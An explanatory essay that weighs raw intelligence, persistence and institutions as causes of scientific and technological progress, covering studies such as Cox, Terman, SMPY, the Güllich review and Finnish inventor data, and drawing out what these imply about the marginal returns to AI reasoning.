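# Intelligence, persistence and institutions as causes of historical progress, and what they imply for AI

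## What is being compared, and what it means for one cause to matter more

Scholars disagree about what produced major advances such as the steam engine, the germ theory of disease and the theory of evolution. Some credit people of exceptional reasoning ability. Others put more weight on character, especially persistence, ambition and curiosity. Economic historians often point to institutions, meaning the laws, universities and markets that let talented people work and gave them a reason to.

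The question now has practical consequences because AI companies are trying to build systems that reason better than any person and to run them in very large numbers. If a shortage of reasoning ability limited past advances, a large new supply should speed up the next ones a great deal. If persistence or institutions were the main causes, abundant machine intelligence may have a smaller or slower effect than many people expect. People disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "intelligence" and "matters more" in several senses and shift between them.

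### Raw intelligence, non-cognitive traits and institutions

*Raw intelligence* is the ability to reason, learn and solve unfamiliar problems. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement that 52 researchers signed in the 1990s, describes it as a very general mental capability and distinguishes it from book learning and skill at taking tests. Psychologists measure it with IQ tests. The modern Stanford-Binet test covers five areas, which are fluid reasoning, knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual-spatial processing and working memory (Legg and Hutter, 2007, *Universal Intelligence*). Raven's progressive matrices, another common test, uses no words. The test-taker sees a sequence of shapes and picks the shape that continues it. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence.

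Test designers convert the results to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. About two-thirds of people then score between 85 and 115, and only two or three in a hundred score above 130. An IQ score therefore shows where someone ranks among other people, so someone at 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone at 70. Legg and Hutter point out that such a scale suits machines badly, since one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude and the group being compared keeps changing as technology improves. Most IQ tests also include some acquired knowledge, so they don't quite match the definition above. Psychologists separate this "crystallized" intelligence from the "fluid" ability to deal with new problems, and Raven's test comes closer to measuring the fluid kind.

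*Non-cognitive traits* are stable dispositions, other than reasoning ability, that affect what a person achieves. Persistence here means continued effort toward one goal over a long time and through setbacks. *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development* (Malanchini, Allegrini and colleagues, 2024) sorts these traits into motivation, self-regulation and personality, and acknowledges that "non-cognitive" is an imperfect term because it mainly says what they are not. Heckman and Kautz's *Hard Evidence on Soft Skills* lists a similar set of personality traits, goals, motivations and preferences that achievement tests fail to capture. Among the children in England and Wales whom Malanchini and colleagues studied, non-cognitive skills correlated modestly with general cognitive ability, so a researcher who finds an effect of persistence has to check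 whether reasoning ability explains part of it.

*Institutions* are the lasting rules and organisations that shape what people can do and what they can gain by it. In *Economic Performance through Time*, the economist Douglass North (1993) defined them more narrowly, as "humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". He included formal rules such as laws and constitutions, informal norms, and the way people enforce both. He treated organisations separately, as players in a game whose rules the institutions set. The broader definition is more convenient for the history of science and technology, where a university both takes part in the national economy and sets rules for the people who work in it. North's example of why rules matter applies under either definition. People form pirate crews where the rules reward piracy and firms where they reward production, and the same cleverness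 and drive can go into either.

### When "intelligence" means getting what one wants

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit machines as well as people. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), they reviewed more than 70 existing definitions and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the formal version, an agent's score is the sum of how well it does in every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. The formula doesn't include reasoning, planning or learning. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the *effect* of such capacities, whichever ones the agent has.

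That generality is an advantage when the agents are very different from one another, but it is a serious problem for anyone asking what caused historical progress, because it counts other possible causes as intelligence. Suppose the question is whether Darwin owed his success to intelligence or to persistence. Under the goal-achieving definition, any persistence that helped him reach his goals in many settings already counts as intelligence. So does charm, and perhaps political authority. Patel (2026) objected in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that, by this standard, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. The phrase "a wide range of environments" weakens that example somewhat, since Stalin's power depended on one environment in particular, but it doesn't rule out persistence, which a person can bring to any environment.

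If the definition of intelligence includes success at achieving goals, "intelligence causes success" is true whatever the historical record contains. The claim that raw intelligence causes success could be false, since a person can reason superbly and achieve nothing, and we can investigate how often that happens.

### Three meanings of "matters more"

Even with the three candidates held apart, "reasoning ability mattered more than persistence" could be any of these claims:

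1. *It explains more of the differences.* People, or countries, differ in what they achieve, and differences in reasoning ability account for more of that variation than differences in persistence do.
2. *It has the larger marginal return.* Add a little reasoning ability, hold everything else fixed, and progress speeds up by more than it would after a comparable addition of persistence.
3. *It is a necessary condition.* Without reasoning ability of that order the advance would not have happened, or would have happened later, whereas it could have done without the persistence.

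In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, the epidemiologists Rothman and Greenland (2005) use a light switch to show how easily people mistake the factor that changed for the whole cause. When someone flips the switch and the light comes on, the switch seems to be the cause. The wiring, power supply and bulb are just as necessary, but they were already in place, and nobody noticed them until the bulb burned out. Biographies of inventors have a somewhat similar structure, in which the inventor, like the switch, is the part that changed.

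Forecasts about AI depend mainly on the marginal returns to intelligence, because AI adds reasoning ability while the other causes of progress at first stay roughly the same. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). Much of the evidence on human achievement concerns differences between people or places, so estimating a marginal return from it requires extra assumptions, chiefly about how the causes combine.

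### A small worked example

A hypothetical inventor has 4 units of reasoning ability, 3 of persistence and 2 of institutional support. The units are arbitrary, but unlike IQ points they measure amounts, so it makes sense to double them.

Suppose first that output is the three numbers multiplied together:

4 × 3 × 2 = 24

Doubling reasoning ability to 8 doubles output to 48, and doubling persistence or institutional support would do the same. But one more unit of reasoning raises output by 6, one more of persistence by 8, and one more of institutional support by 12, so adding a unit of the scarcest input raises output most. The inputs are also *complements*, meaning that each becomes more useful when there is more of the others. With institutional support at 4 instead of 2, one more unit of reasoning would add 12 instead of 6.

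Now suppose that output equals the smallest of the three inputs, as the number of finished cars depends on whichever part the factory has fewest of:

smallest of (4, 3, 2) = 2

Doubling reasoning ability doesn't raise output at all, because institutional support is the *bottleneck*, the scarce input that limits output however much there is of the others. If reasoning had been the scarce input, with reasoning at 2, persistence at 3 and institutional support at 4, doubling reasoning would have raised output from 2 to 3. Persistence would then be the bottleneck, so even multiplying reasoning by a hundred would still give 3.

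Under both rules, all three inputs are necessary, because output is zero if any one of them is zero. Evidence that past advances required great intelligence, great persistence or good laws therefore doesn't show which rule is closer to the truth, and the two rules give opposite forecasts for a world in which reasoning becomes abundant. Real research probably falls somewhere between them, and where it falls varies by field. Mathematicians need little besides time and other mathematicians, while drug researchers have to wait for trials in patients.

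Comparing marginal returns also requires a common unit, and there is no agreed way to decide how large an improvement in patent law is equivalent to five IQ points. One could compare them by what each costs to supply, in which case a cheap input with a modest return may be worth more than an expensive one with a large return.

The multiplication rule also means that shares of credit do not add up to 100%. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who neither smoke nor drink, 1 in 100,000 develops it each year. The rate is 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink, and 12 for those who do both. Without smoking, the last group's rate would fall from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. Without drinking, it would fall from 12 to 4, so drinking accounts for 67%. The shares total more than 100% because many of the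 cases needed both causes, and each calculation counts those cases in full. So even if institutions explain most of historical progress, it doesn't follow that intelligence can explain only a little.

### Causes that everyone shares

Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. Rothman and Greenland describe two farmers. One feeds yellow corn to several strains, sees only one turn yellow, and concludes that the trait is genetic. The other keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. The trait requires both the genes and the corn. Each farmer correctly explains the differences among his own birds, but he can't detect the cause they all share.

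Human medicine has a close parallel in phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that can cause intellectual disability. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, explain that the disability requires both the relevant gene variants and a diet high in phenylalanine, a component of protein. Because nearly everyone eats such a diet, genes explain virtually all the variation between people and diet explains almost none, yet changing the diet prevents the disability. Diet therefore matters little if causes are judged by how much variation they explain, but a great deal if they are judged by the effect of changing them.

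Rose (1985) warned in *Sick individuals and sick populations* that studies comparing individuals within a population will fail to detect a necessary cause that is equally present throughout it. They will only identify who is susceptible. For example, if everyone in a country smoked the same number of cigarettes, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease in such studies.

The same problem arises if we extend the inventor example to four people in each of two countries. The countries have identical people and differ only in institutional support, which is 2 in country A and 6 in country B. Output is again the product of the three inputs.

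| Person | Reasoning | Persistence | Output in country A | Output in country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 72 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 12 | 36 |

A psychologist who works only in country A finds a sixfold gap between the best and worst performers. Personal traits explain all of it, because everyone in the country has the same institutions. An economist who compares the two national averages finds a threefold gap, and institutions explain all of it, because personal traits have the same averages in both countries. Both are correct. Real studies are messier, but researchers who compare people within one country still tend to credit personal traits, while those who compare countries tend to credit institutions.

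The psychologist would also report that persistence matters more than reasoning, but only because persistence varies threefold among these four people and reasoning only twofold. The two enter the formula in the same way. If a university had admitted only persons 1 and 2, reasoning would seem not to matter.

A claim about causes needs a *level of analysis*, which may be the person, the group (such as a laboratory or firm) or the whole society. In Pearce and Vandenbroucke's example, tobacco harms cells, individuals smoke it, and it spreads further where the industry has free access to poor and badly informed customers. An effect at one level may not carry over to another. A cleverer lawyer wins more cases, but if every lawyer became cleverer, the total number of cases won would stay the same. An inventor whose rivals copy his design may gain almost nothing while society gains a great deal.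 In a laboratory, one member's persistence can make up for another's lack of it, which no study of people working alone would reveal.

Part of raw intelligence is also shared by everyone being compared. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, answers the charge that intelligence is overrated. Its page *Isn't intelligence overrated?* uses "intelligence" to mean what separates humans from mice, not what separates nerds from jocks. Every inventor and every failed inventor had a human brain, so comparisons among people can't measure what having a human brain contributed. Even if those comparisons showed that IQ has a weak effect on achievement, going well beyond the human range could still have a very large effect, though the comparisons wouldn't establish that it does.

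A cause's strength also changes from one period to the next. Rothman and Greenland observe that this strength depends on how common the cause's complements are in the population at the time. In the table, one more unit of reasoning is worth three times as much to a person in country B as to the same person in country A. An estimate of what reasoning ability added in eighteenth-century Britain therefore applies to a place with the instruments, capital and law of that time, and the figure for a modern laboratory could be higher or lower.

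## Lives of eminent people, studied in retrospect

The oldest way to weigh ability against character is to pick people who achieved a great deal and work backwards through their lives. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the English scientist Francis Galton took eminent judges, statesmen, commanders, scientists and poets and counted how many of their relatives had also become eminent. Galton is best known for holding that mental ability is the main driver of extreme achievement, but Kell and Wai (2019) point out in *Right-Tail Range Restriction* that he also thought intense energy and persistence were necessary. His "natural ability" combined intellectual capacity, zeal, and the power to do a great deal of laborious work, and he held that all three were necessary. His counts of relatives couldn't separate the three, because family members tend to resemble each other in all of them and often share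 tutors, money and connections too.

### Cox's study of 301 eminent people

The psychologist Cox (1926), in *The early mental traits of three hundred geniuses*, tried to quantify the separate traits. Her book was a companion to Lewis Terman's study of gifted children, which followed children with high test scores to see what became of them. Cox instead chose people who had become eminent and asked how they would have scored when young. She took 301 people from the top of a list by the psychologist James McKeen Cattell, who had ranked historical figures by the space they occupied in biographical dictionaries.

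None of them had taken an intelligence test, so Cox relied on biographies. Psychologists at that time defined IQ as a child's mental age divided by actual age, times 100. A six-year-old who could do what an average nine-year-old could do therefore had an IQ of 150. Raters read about each person's early reading, letters, schoolwork and projects, and judged the age at which an average child would have done the same. They estimated an IQ of 190 for John Stuart Mill, who began Greek at three. When the records were thin, the raters had little reason to place a child far above average. Cox argued that the true IQs were substantially higher than the estimates and devised a correction.

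Cox and one assistant also rated 100 of the 301 people on 67 character traits. They stood out from ordinary people for their strength of character, activity, mental power and persistence. Cox concluded that people with high intelligence and extreme persistence become more eminent than people with the highest intelligence and somewhat less persistence. Writers still cite this as evidence that character matters more than intelligence.

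The ratings are a weak basis for such a fine comparison. The correlation between the two raters' scores averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.83, depending on the trait. With that much random error, a trait whose true correlation with eminence was 0.50 would show a correlation of only about 0.36 in a single rater's scores. Both raters also knew that the people they were rating had succeeded. This may have biased their scores in the same direction, which the correlation between them wouldn't reveal. Biographers tend to describe years of fruitless work as persistence if the work eventually succeeded, and as obstinacy if it didn't.

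Cox also had no comparison group of equally clever and persistent people who never became eminent. She could show that eminent people were usually persistent, but she could not estimate how often persistent people become eminent. Her data would be consistent with nearly all of them failing.

### What an IQ inferred from a biography measures

Cox's IQ estimates introduce a circularity, because the raters inferred intelligence from early achievements and she then compared it with later achievements. A boy who reads Greek at three is surely bright, but he also has a father who teaches him Greek and the patience to sit through the lessons. His estimated IQ reflects all three. This is a milder version of the problem with defining intelligence as success at reaching goals.

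Fame also distorts the estimates. Biographers search harder for childhood letters and anecdotes when the adult was very famous, and raters find more signs of precocity when they have more records. That alone would make the most eminent people look the most intelligent.

Dean Keith Simonton and Anna Song re-examined 282 of Cox's cases in *Eminence, IQ, physical and mental health, and achievement domain* (2009), adding unpublished health data from a follow-up that Cox had co-written in 1936. Eminence still rose with estimated IQ. Estimated IQ was higher among those with better mental health in early life and, surprisingly, among those with worse physical health. Illness may have led some children to read more. Children kept indoors may also have left more writing for raters to judge, which could have raised their estimated IQs.

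In a later review, *Reverse engineering genius*, Simonton (2016) judged the relation between IQ and genius to be small. He argued that the relation depends heavily on assessing ability in the person's own field, on traits such as persistence and openness to experience, and on unusual experiences, including childhood hardship. He also noted that the dictionary definition of genius as an IQ above 140 comes from an arbitrary cut-off that Terman chose for the children he studied, and that working backwards from recognised geniuses might yield quite a different group.

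### Why the correlation is small among the eminent

Correlations shrink when a study includes only people with similar scores, a problem statisticians call *range restriction*. A small correlation among geniuses therefore does not mean that intelligence has a small effect.

Take a population in which IQ and achievement correlate at 0.50. IQ then accounts for a quarter of the variation in achievement (0.50 squared), and everything else accounts for three-quarters. Now study a group chosen for high IQ, in which the spread of scores is 30% of normal, so that the standard deviation is 4.5 points instead of 15. That is roughly the spread within the top 1% of the population. The variation due to IQ falls to 0.25 × 0.30², or 0.0225, while the variation due to everything else stays at 0.75. The new correlation is

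√(0.0225 ÷ 0.7725) ≈ 0.17

IQ now explains about 3% of the differences in achievement instead of 25%, but an extra IQ point still raises achievement by the same amount as before. Anyone who reads the 0.17 correlation as a measure of how much intelligence matters will therefore badly underestimate its effect.

Popular writers often make this inference. Kell and Wai quote Malcolm Gladwell's claim that beyond an IQ of about 120, further points bring no measurable real-world advantage, and a similar claim about scientists from the psychologist Anders Ericsson and his co-author Robert Pool. Kell and Wai compare such findings with the trivial and sometimes negative correlation between height and performance among professional basketball players, which nobody takes to mean that height is useless in basketball.

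Their remedy is to study experts who differ widely in both success and ability, including the very best. For example, they compare American politicians and rich people, using attendance at a university with very high average test scores as a rough stand-in for ability in the top 1%. About 41% of senators had attended one, compared with 21% of House members. So had 43% of billionaires, compared with 34% of people worth at least $30 million. This is only weak evidence that more ability keeps helping at the top, because such universities also admit the children of the rich and introduce their students to powerful people.

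Range restriction affects persistence too. If nearly everyone in Cox's sample was extremely persistent, persistence would also correlate weakly with eminence within it.

### How selection creates a trade-off

The calculation above assumed that someone chose the group by IQ. Cox chose hers by achievement, and that causes a further distortion.

Suppose nine people each score 1, 2 or 3 for reasoning and 1, 2 or 3 for persistence, with every combination occurring once, so that the two traits are unrelated. If a person becomes eminent only when the two scores add up to at least 5, three people qualify: one with 3 for both, one with 3 for reasoning and 2 for persistence, and one with 2 for reasoning and 3 for persistence. The person with the lowest reasoning score of the three has 3 for persistence, while the other two average 2.5. A historian who studied only these three might conclude that less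 brilliant people tend to have stronger characters.

This is *collider bias*, a false association between two causes that appears when people are selected based on a result of both. (The name comes from causal diagrams, where the arrows from the two causes collide at the result.) *Jumping to Conclusions* gives an example from volleyball. Height and jumping ability are unrelated in the general population, but short people who can't jump high rarely play competitively, so shorter players tend to jump higher.

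Cox's conclusion about persistence closely resembles the historian's. In the nine-person world, the eminent person with less than the highest reasoning always has the highest persistence, even though the rule for becoming eminent gives the two traits equal weight. Stories of geniuses who made up for ordinary talent with great effort may all be true, but we would expect to find them whether persistence mattered more than reasoning, less, or the same.

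### Early and late success among top performers

The largest recent study of this kind has the same problem. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, a review in *Science*, combined 19 datasets covering 34,839 adult top performers, including Olympic athletes, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous composers. They asked whether the best adults had already stood out when young.

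Most top adult performers had not been top performers when young. In sport, 82% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors never did so as seniors, and 72% of international seniors had not competed internationally as juniors. Nearly 90% of all athletes who competed internationally at either age did so at only one. The overlap between the world's top ten chess players under the age of 14 and the adult top ten was similarly small.

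Early performance is still a good predictor of adult success. The same review calculates that international juniors had about 49 times the odds of other young athletes of reaching senior international championships. But there are so many more of the other athletes that they can still make up most of the successful adults. In a hypothetical population of 100,000 young athletes, 1,000 are international juniors, and 180 of them succeed as adults, as do 440 of the other 99,000. The juniors' odds are about 49 times as high, but 71% of the successful adults were not international juniors. *Why the tails come apart* describes the general pattern, in which people who are extreme on a predictor are seldom equally extreme on the outcome. For example, many thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player but do not play in the NBA.

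One of the review's comparisons is even less informative about prediction. In it, the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people. Because the second group is five times the size of the first, the two would be 80% different even if every one of the children became a top earner. If the children were four times as likely as the average person to become top earners, the figure would still be about 97%.

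More surprisingly, the review concludes that, at the highest levels, peak performance is negatively associated with early performance. Güllich and colleagues compared 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won, and found that the laureates' work had ranked lower in citations early on. German laureates had been less likely to win a scholarship as students than winners of the top national science award, and had taken longer to become full professors. World-class athletes had progressed more slowly than national-class ones, and had practised their main sport less and other sports more. Chess players who reached the world's top three peaked 48 rating points above those who ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points below them at 14. The chess comparison involves only 24 players, so one or two unusual careers could shift it a good deal.

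The review suggests that a broad start helps people find the field that suits them, makes them better learners and protects them from burnout. Beautiful Minds' *Rethinking the Origins of Greatness* connected the findings with an older argument that motivation and sustained effort multiply over time and eventually outweigh early talent. But the review's comparisons don't measure motivation, and its finding on practice fits poorly with that argument, because the athletes who had practised their main sport more were less successful. If a negative association with later success proved that early talent is overrated, it would prove the same of hard work.

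### The objection that selection explains the result

Critics soon argued that selection could explain these results. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asked whether the review had selected on a collider, and remarked that short players seem to do well in today's NBA. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* quotes Michel Nivard's fuller argument that early and adult performance can be positively related in the whole population but negatively related among the elite. The negative relationship would then be a "mechanical consequence of selection" and not evidence against a causal role for early performance.

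A made-up population of 300 people shows how this works. Each person has an early score and an adult score, both from 1 to 3, and the elite sample contains everyone whose scores add up to at least 5.

| Early score | People with adult score 1 | People with adult score 2 | People with adult score 3 | Average adult score, everyone | Average adult score, elite sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 1.5 | nobody qualifies |
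| 2 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Better early performers do better as adults in the whole population but worse in the elite sample. This happens because someone with a middling start gets into the sample only by becoming outstanding later, while an early star can get in with a merely good adult career.

The reversal depends on the rule for entering the sample, though. If the sample had contained everyone with an adult score of at least 2, whatever their early score, the averages would have been 2.3, 2.4 and 2.7, and the relation would have stayed positive. So Nivard's objection is strongest where early success itself helps people get into the comparison group. That seems likely in sport, since academies and national squads pick promising juniors and keep supporting them. It is plausible for Nobel nominees, some of whom probably owe their nomination to a long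 and distinguished record and others to one late discovery. The objection fits the chess comparison less well, because players were included based only on their adult rankings.

*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on selection bias in research on expertise, tested the idea more fully. Its simulations, and data following chess players and athletes over time, showed that selection alone can weaken or reverse a predictor's apparent effect. The size of this distortion depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the researcher defines the elite. Selection can also make a weak positive effect and a weak negative one look the same.

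Güllich and colleagues had anticipated a related complaint. They argued that range restriction and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones) could not explain a negative association, or predictors that point in opposite directions for juniors and for world-class adults. They are right that simple range restriction shrinks a correlation without changing its sign, but collider bias can change the sign, so their argument doesn't answer Nivard's objection. They have since written two more letters to *Science*, which Macnamara (2026), one of the four authors, lists as *Associations and populations* and *Target population, sampling, and relevant conclusions*.

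The review contains a better defence, which is that learning what separates the best from the nearly best requires comparing those two groups. The negative association may well describe elite performers accurately. But the review also suggests that football coaches replace some training with another sport, and that piano teachers encourage pupils to take up a second instrument. This advice assumes that breadth causes later success, which a comparison among people who have already succeeded can't establish.

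### What can still be learned by working backwards

A retrospective sample is the right one for questions about people who succeeded. For example, a sports federation that admits only international juniors would miss about 70% of future champions, and collider bias doesn't affect that figure. Retrospective studies can also refute claims that something is necessary for success. Many Nobel laureates and world champions were unremarkable compared with their peers when young, so early stardom isn't necessary for reaching the top.

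Showing that something *is* necessary is harder. If every eminent scientist in a well-documented sample had high ability and great persistence, that would be a reason to suspect that both are required, as Galton believed. To confirm this, researchers would have to check that people who lacked one of them failed, and such people rarely have biographers. Even then, the result would not show how much more a person achieves with a little more of either. To estimate that, researchers have to measure people before anyone knows who will succeed, and keep track of the ones who don't.

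## Test scores followed forward into invention, science and income

Two kinds of study measure people before anyone knows how they will turn out. Cohort researchers recruit a group, usually of children or students, and follow them for several decades. Register researchers link existing government records, such as conscription tests, tax returns and patents, for much of a country's population. Cohorts give more detail about each person, but the best-known ones on this subject contain only gifted people, while registers also include people who aren't gifted.

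### Terman's children and the two missed laureates

Cox's book accompanied the study of the first large cohort. In the 1920s Terman gave the Stanford-Binet test to Californian schoolchildren and picked 1,528 with extremely high scores. Their average age was about 11 and their mean IQ was 151. He and his successors followed them into middle age. Simonton describes their later lives in a Nautilus excerpt from his book *The Genius Checklist* (2018). Many became professors, doctors, lawyers or engineers, but none became as famous as Freud or Pavlov, and none won a Nobel Prize. William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom Terman had tested as boys and rejected because they scored too low, both won the physics prize. Shockley shared it in 1956 for the transistor, and Alvarez won it in 1968 for his work on elementary particles.

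Critics have used this story since the early 1990s as evidence that IQ tests miss genius. It proves that a child can fall below Terman's cut-off and still win a Nobel Prize. But Nobel Prizes are so rare that a group of 1,528 children can hardly show whether the test was any use for predicting such achievements.

Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman*, simulated Terman's selection from 168,000 candidates, allowing for errors in the test scores. They found that he was unlikely to pick a future laureate, mostly because laureates are so rare and his cut-off was so high. For a rough calculation, suppose the children in Terman's group, who made up 0.9% of the candidates, were 20 times as likely as the others to win a Nobel Prize. Each of the two laureates would still have had only about a 16% chance of being in the group, and Terman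 would have had a 71% chance of missing both. Even if his children had been 100 times as likely to win, he would have missed both 27% of the time. So Terman could easily have missed both laureates whether the test was useless or very informative.

The essay *Genius Revisited Revisited* makes a similar argument about Hunter College Elementary School, a selective school in New York whose pupils mostly did well but produced no Nobel laureates either. It adds that IQ tests given very early in childhood exaggerate how unusual the selected children are, because of regression to the mean.

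Simonton also reports that the successful and unsuccessful men in Terman's group had similar IQs, and concludes that intelligence did not determine which of them succeeded. But Terman had admitted all of them for their extremely high scores, and this range restriction would make the difference in IQ small even if intelligence did affect success.

### Differences within the top 1%

Gladwell's claim that extra ability stops mattering above some level is an example of what psychologists call the *threshold hypothesis*. Testing it requires an exam that separates people far above that level, but on most tests very able people all get nearly full marks.

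The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth got round this by giving 13-year-olds the SAT, the American university entrance test, which is designed for people four or five years older. The study has five cohorts with more than 5,000 participants in total (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006, *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*). Under the scoring of the time, 500 out of 800 on the mathematics part put a 13-year-old in the top 1 in 200, and 700 in the top 1 in 10,000. Lubinski and Benbow, who direct the study, estimate that the top 1% spans more than a third of the range of ability (2021, *Intellectual Precocity*). If so, treating everyone in the top 1% as equally clever loses a lot of information.

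In *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls who had scored in the top 1% for 20 years and compared the highest-scoring quarter with the lowest. The highest quarter were more likely to hold a patent or a tenured or tenure-track post at one of the top 50 American universities. Lubinski and Benbow summarise a later comparison of more than 2,300 participants, in which the highest quarter were also more likely to have doctorates, scientific publications and incomes in the top 5%. Even the lowest quarter did much better than the general population, in which about 1% of people hold a patent and fewer than 2% have a doctorate.

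Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) reports that 18 of 2,409 participants had tenure-track posts in mathematics or science at top-50 universities. Their mathematics scores at 13 averaged 697, and the lowest, 580, was well above the mark for the top 1 in 200. The group is small, but it included nobody who had only just made it into the top 1%.

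In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) sorted 1,586 participants by their highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate). Within each group, the share who had a patent or scientific publication rose with the mathematics score at 13. They compared people with the same level of degree because high scores might matter mainly by helping people get into universities, which admit students partly on test results and then supply the laboratories and supervisors that lead to patents and papers.

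Grouping people by degree can cause collider bias, because earning a degree depends on both ability and other traits. Here the bias probably makes the effect of ability look somewhat smaller than it is, since the lower scorers who finished doctorates may have been unusually determined.

Schooling could distort the results the other way. Lubinski and Benbow report that participants who had skipped grades or taken advanced courses went on to produce more research than equally able participants who hadn't. If the highest scorers were also more likely to have done either, some of their later advantage came from their schooling.

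I don't think that rescues the threshold hypothesis, at least for these outcomes.

Nothing in these results suggests that teaching alone produced the whole relationship between test scores and later achievement, including the part found among people with the same degrees. The results don't show whether more ability keeps helping with advances on the scale of the germ theory of disease, because patents and professorships are far more common achievements.

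People with exceptional test scores also differ widely in what they go on to achieve. Lubinski and Benbow report on 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. About 44% earned a doctorate, 15% held a patent and 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university. In a similar group of 259 people from a talent search at Duke University, the figures were 37%, 9% and 4.3%. These rates are many times the national ones, yet at least 85% of each group had no patents three decades later.

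The scores were also incomplete measures of reasoning. At the end of the 1970s, 563 participants also took a test of spatial ability, the capacity to picture and manipulate shapes. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Their mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in which field they had contributed to, and adding the spatial score raised this to 18%. Talent searches that use only mathematical and verbal tests miss about half of the people in the top 1% for spatial ability.

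### Working hours among elite science students

Early test scores can predict career success about as well as a much longer selection process. Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, compared 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% before age 13 with graduate students at top-ranked American programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-30s the two groups had similarly successful careers, although universities had chosen the graduate students after seeing many more years of their work.

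The graduate students came from a sample of 714 recruited in 1992, when they were in their first or second year at programmes ranked in the top 15 for their subject. McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2020), in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, followed them up 25 years later to see which had become leaders. Leaders included full professors at research-intensive universities and people with at least 20 patents, 75 publications or $2.75 million in federal research grants. Of the 714, 152 (21%) qualified.

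The leaders had not scored significantly higher than the others on the GRE, the graduate school entrance test, but the test was too easy for this group. The average quantitative score was 742 out of 800, and about 30% of the men had the maximum. The test can't distinguish the mathematical ability of two students who both score 800, so the result is weak evidence about whether ability still mattered among them. McCabe and colleagues themselves call the test inappropriate for that purpose.

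In their mid-30s, the men who became leaders did work longer hours than the other men, 56.5 a week compared with 49.4. Among women the figures were 51.9 and 46.0. The leaders were also willing to work longer hours in an ideal job. These figures cover only about three-quarters of the sample, and cause could run in either direction. The comparison group includes people who had left science for careers with shorter hours, and scientists who are already doing well have more reason to work long hours.

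Answers from the start of graduate school are better evidence because the students gave them before their careers began. Female students who later became leaders were already spending 58.4 hours a week on research and study, compared with 51.2 for the other women. The difference in working time was not significant among men, but future leaders spent about four hours less on leisure. They also cared less about avoiding stress and weekend work. Future leaders of both sexes described themselves as more self-confident and dominant.

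McCabe and colleagues compared the groups on more than 100 scales and survey items without correcting for the number of comparisons, so several differences probably arose by chance. They say they emphasize the overall pattern, not any single result. That pattern is fairly convincing evidence that focus on work helps people who are already very able. It can't establish that focus matters more than ability, because the researchers could measure the full range of hours but not of ability. Working long hours is also not quite the same as persistence, which includes carrying on after failure.

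### Inventors among Finnish men

Finland's registers cover the whole range of ability. Most Finnish men do military service at around age 20 and take a two-hour test of verbal, arithmetic and visuospatial reasoning. The visuospatial part resembles Raven's matrices. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) linked the visuospatial scores of 352,668 men born between 1961 and 1984 to their parents' census records and to applications at the European Patent Office. Of these men, 4,754, or about 1.3%, were inventors.

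About 900 of the 17,600 men in the top 5% of scorers became inventors, a rate of 5.1%, compared with 1.1% of everyone else. The top scorers still made up only 19% of all inventors. The junior athletes likewise had much better odds than everyone else but supplied a minority of the successes.

Aghion and colleagues then asked how much of the advantage of having a rich father remains after accounting for other differences. They compared sons of fathers in the top 5% of incomes with sons of fathers in the bottom fifth, adding controls at each step.

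| What the comparison takes into account | Extra chance of becoming an inventor with a father in the top 5% of incomes |
|---|---|
| Parents' incomes | 2.5 percentage points |
| Also parents' occupational status | 1.5 |
| Also parents' education | 0.9 |
| Also the son's own test score | 0.7 |

All four rows also adjust for age, region and a few other basic characteristics. In the last row, a score in the top 5% raised a man's chance of becoming an inventor by 3.5 percentage points compared with a score between the 30th and 40th percentiles. That is almost five times the remaining effect of a rich father, though the two comparisons have different starting points and income is only one part of family background. Having a father with a doctorate instead of only basic schooling added 2.8 points. The economists calculated that a man whose father had only basic schooling needed to score 50 percentiles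 higher to make up the difference.

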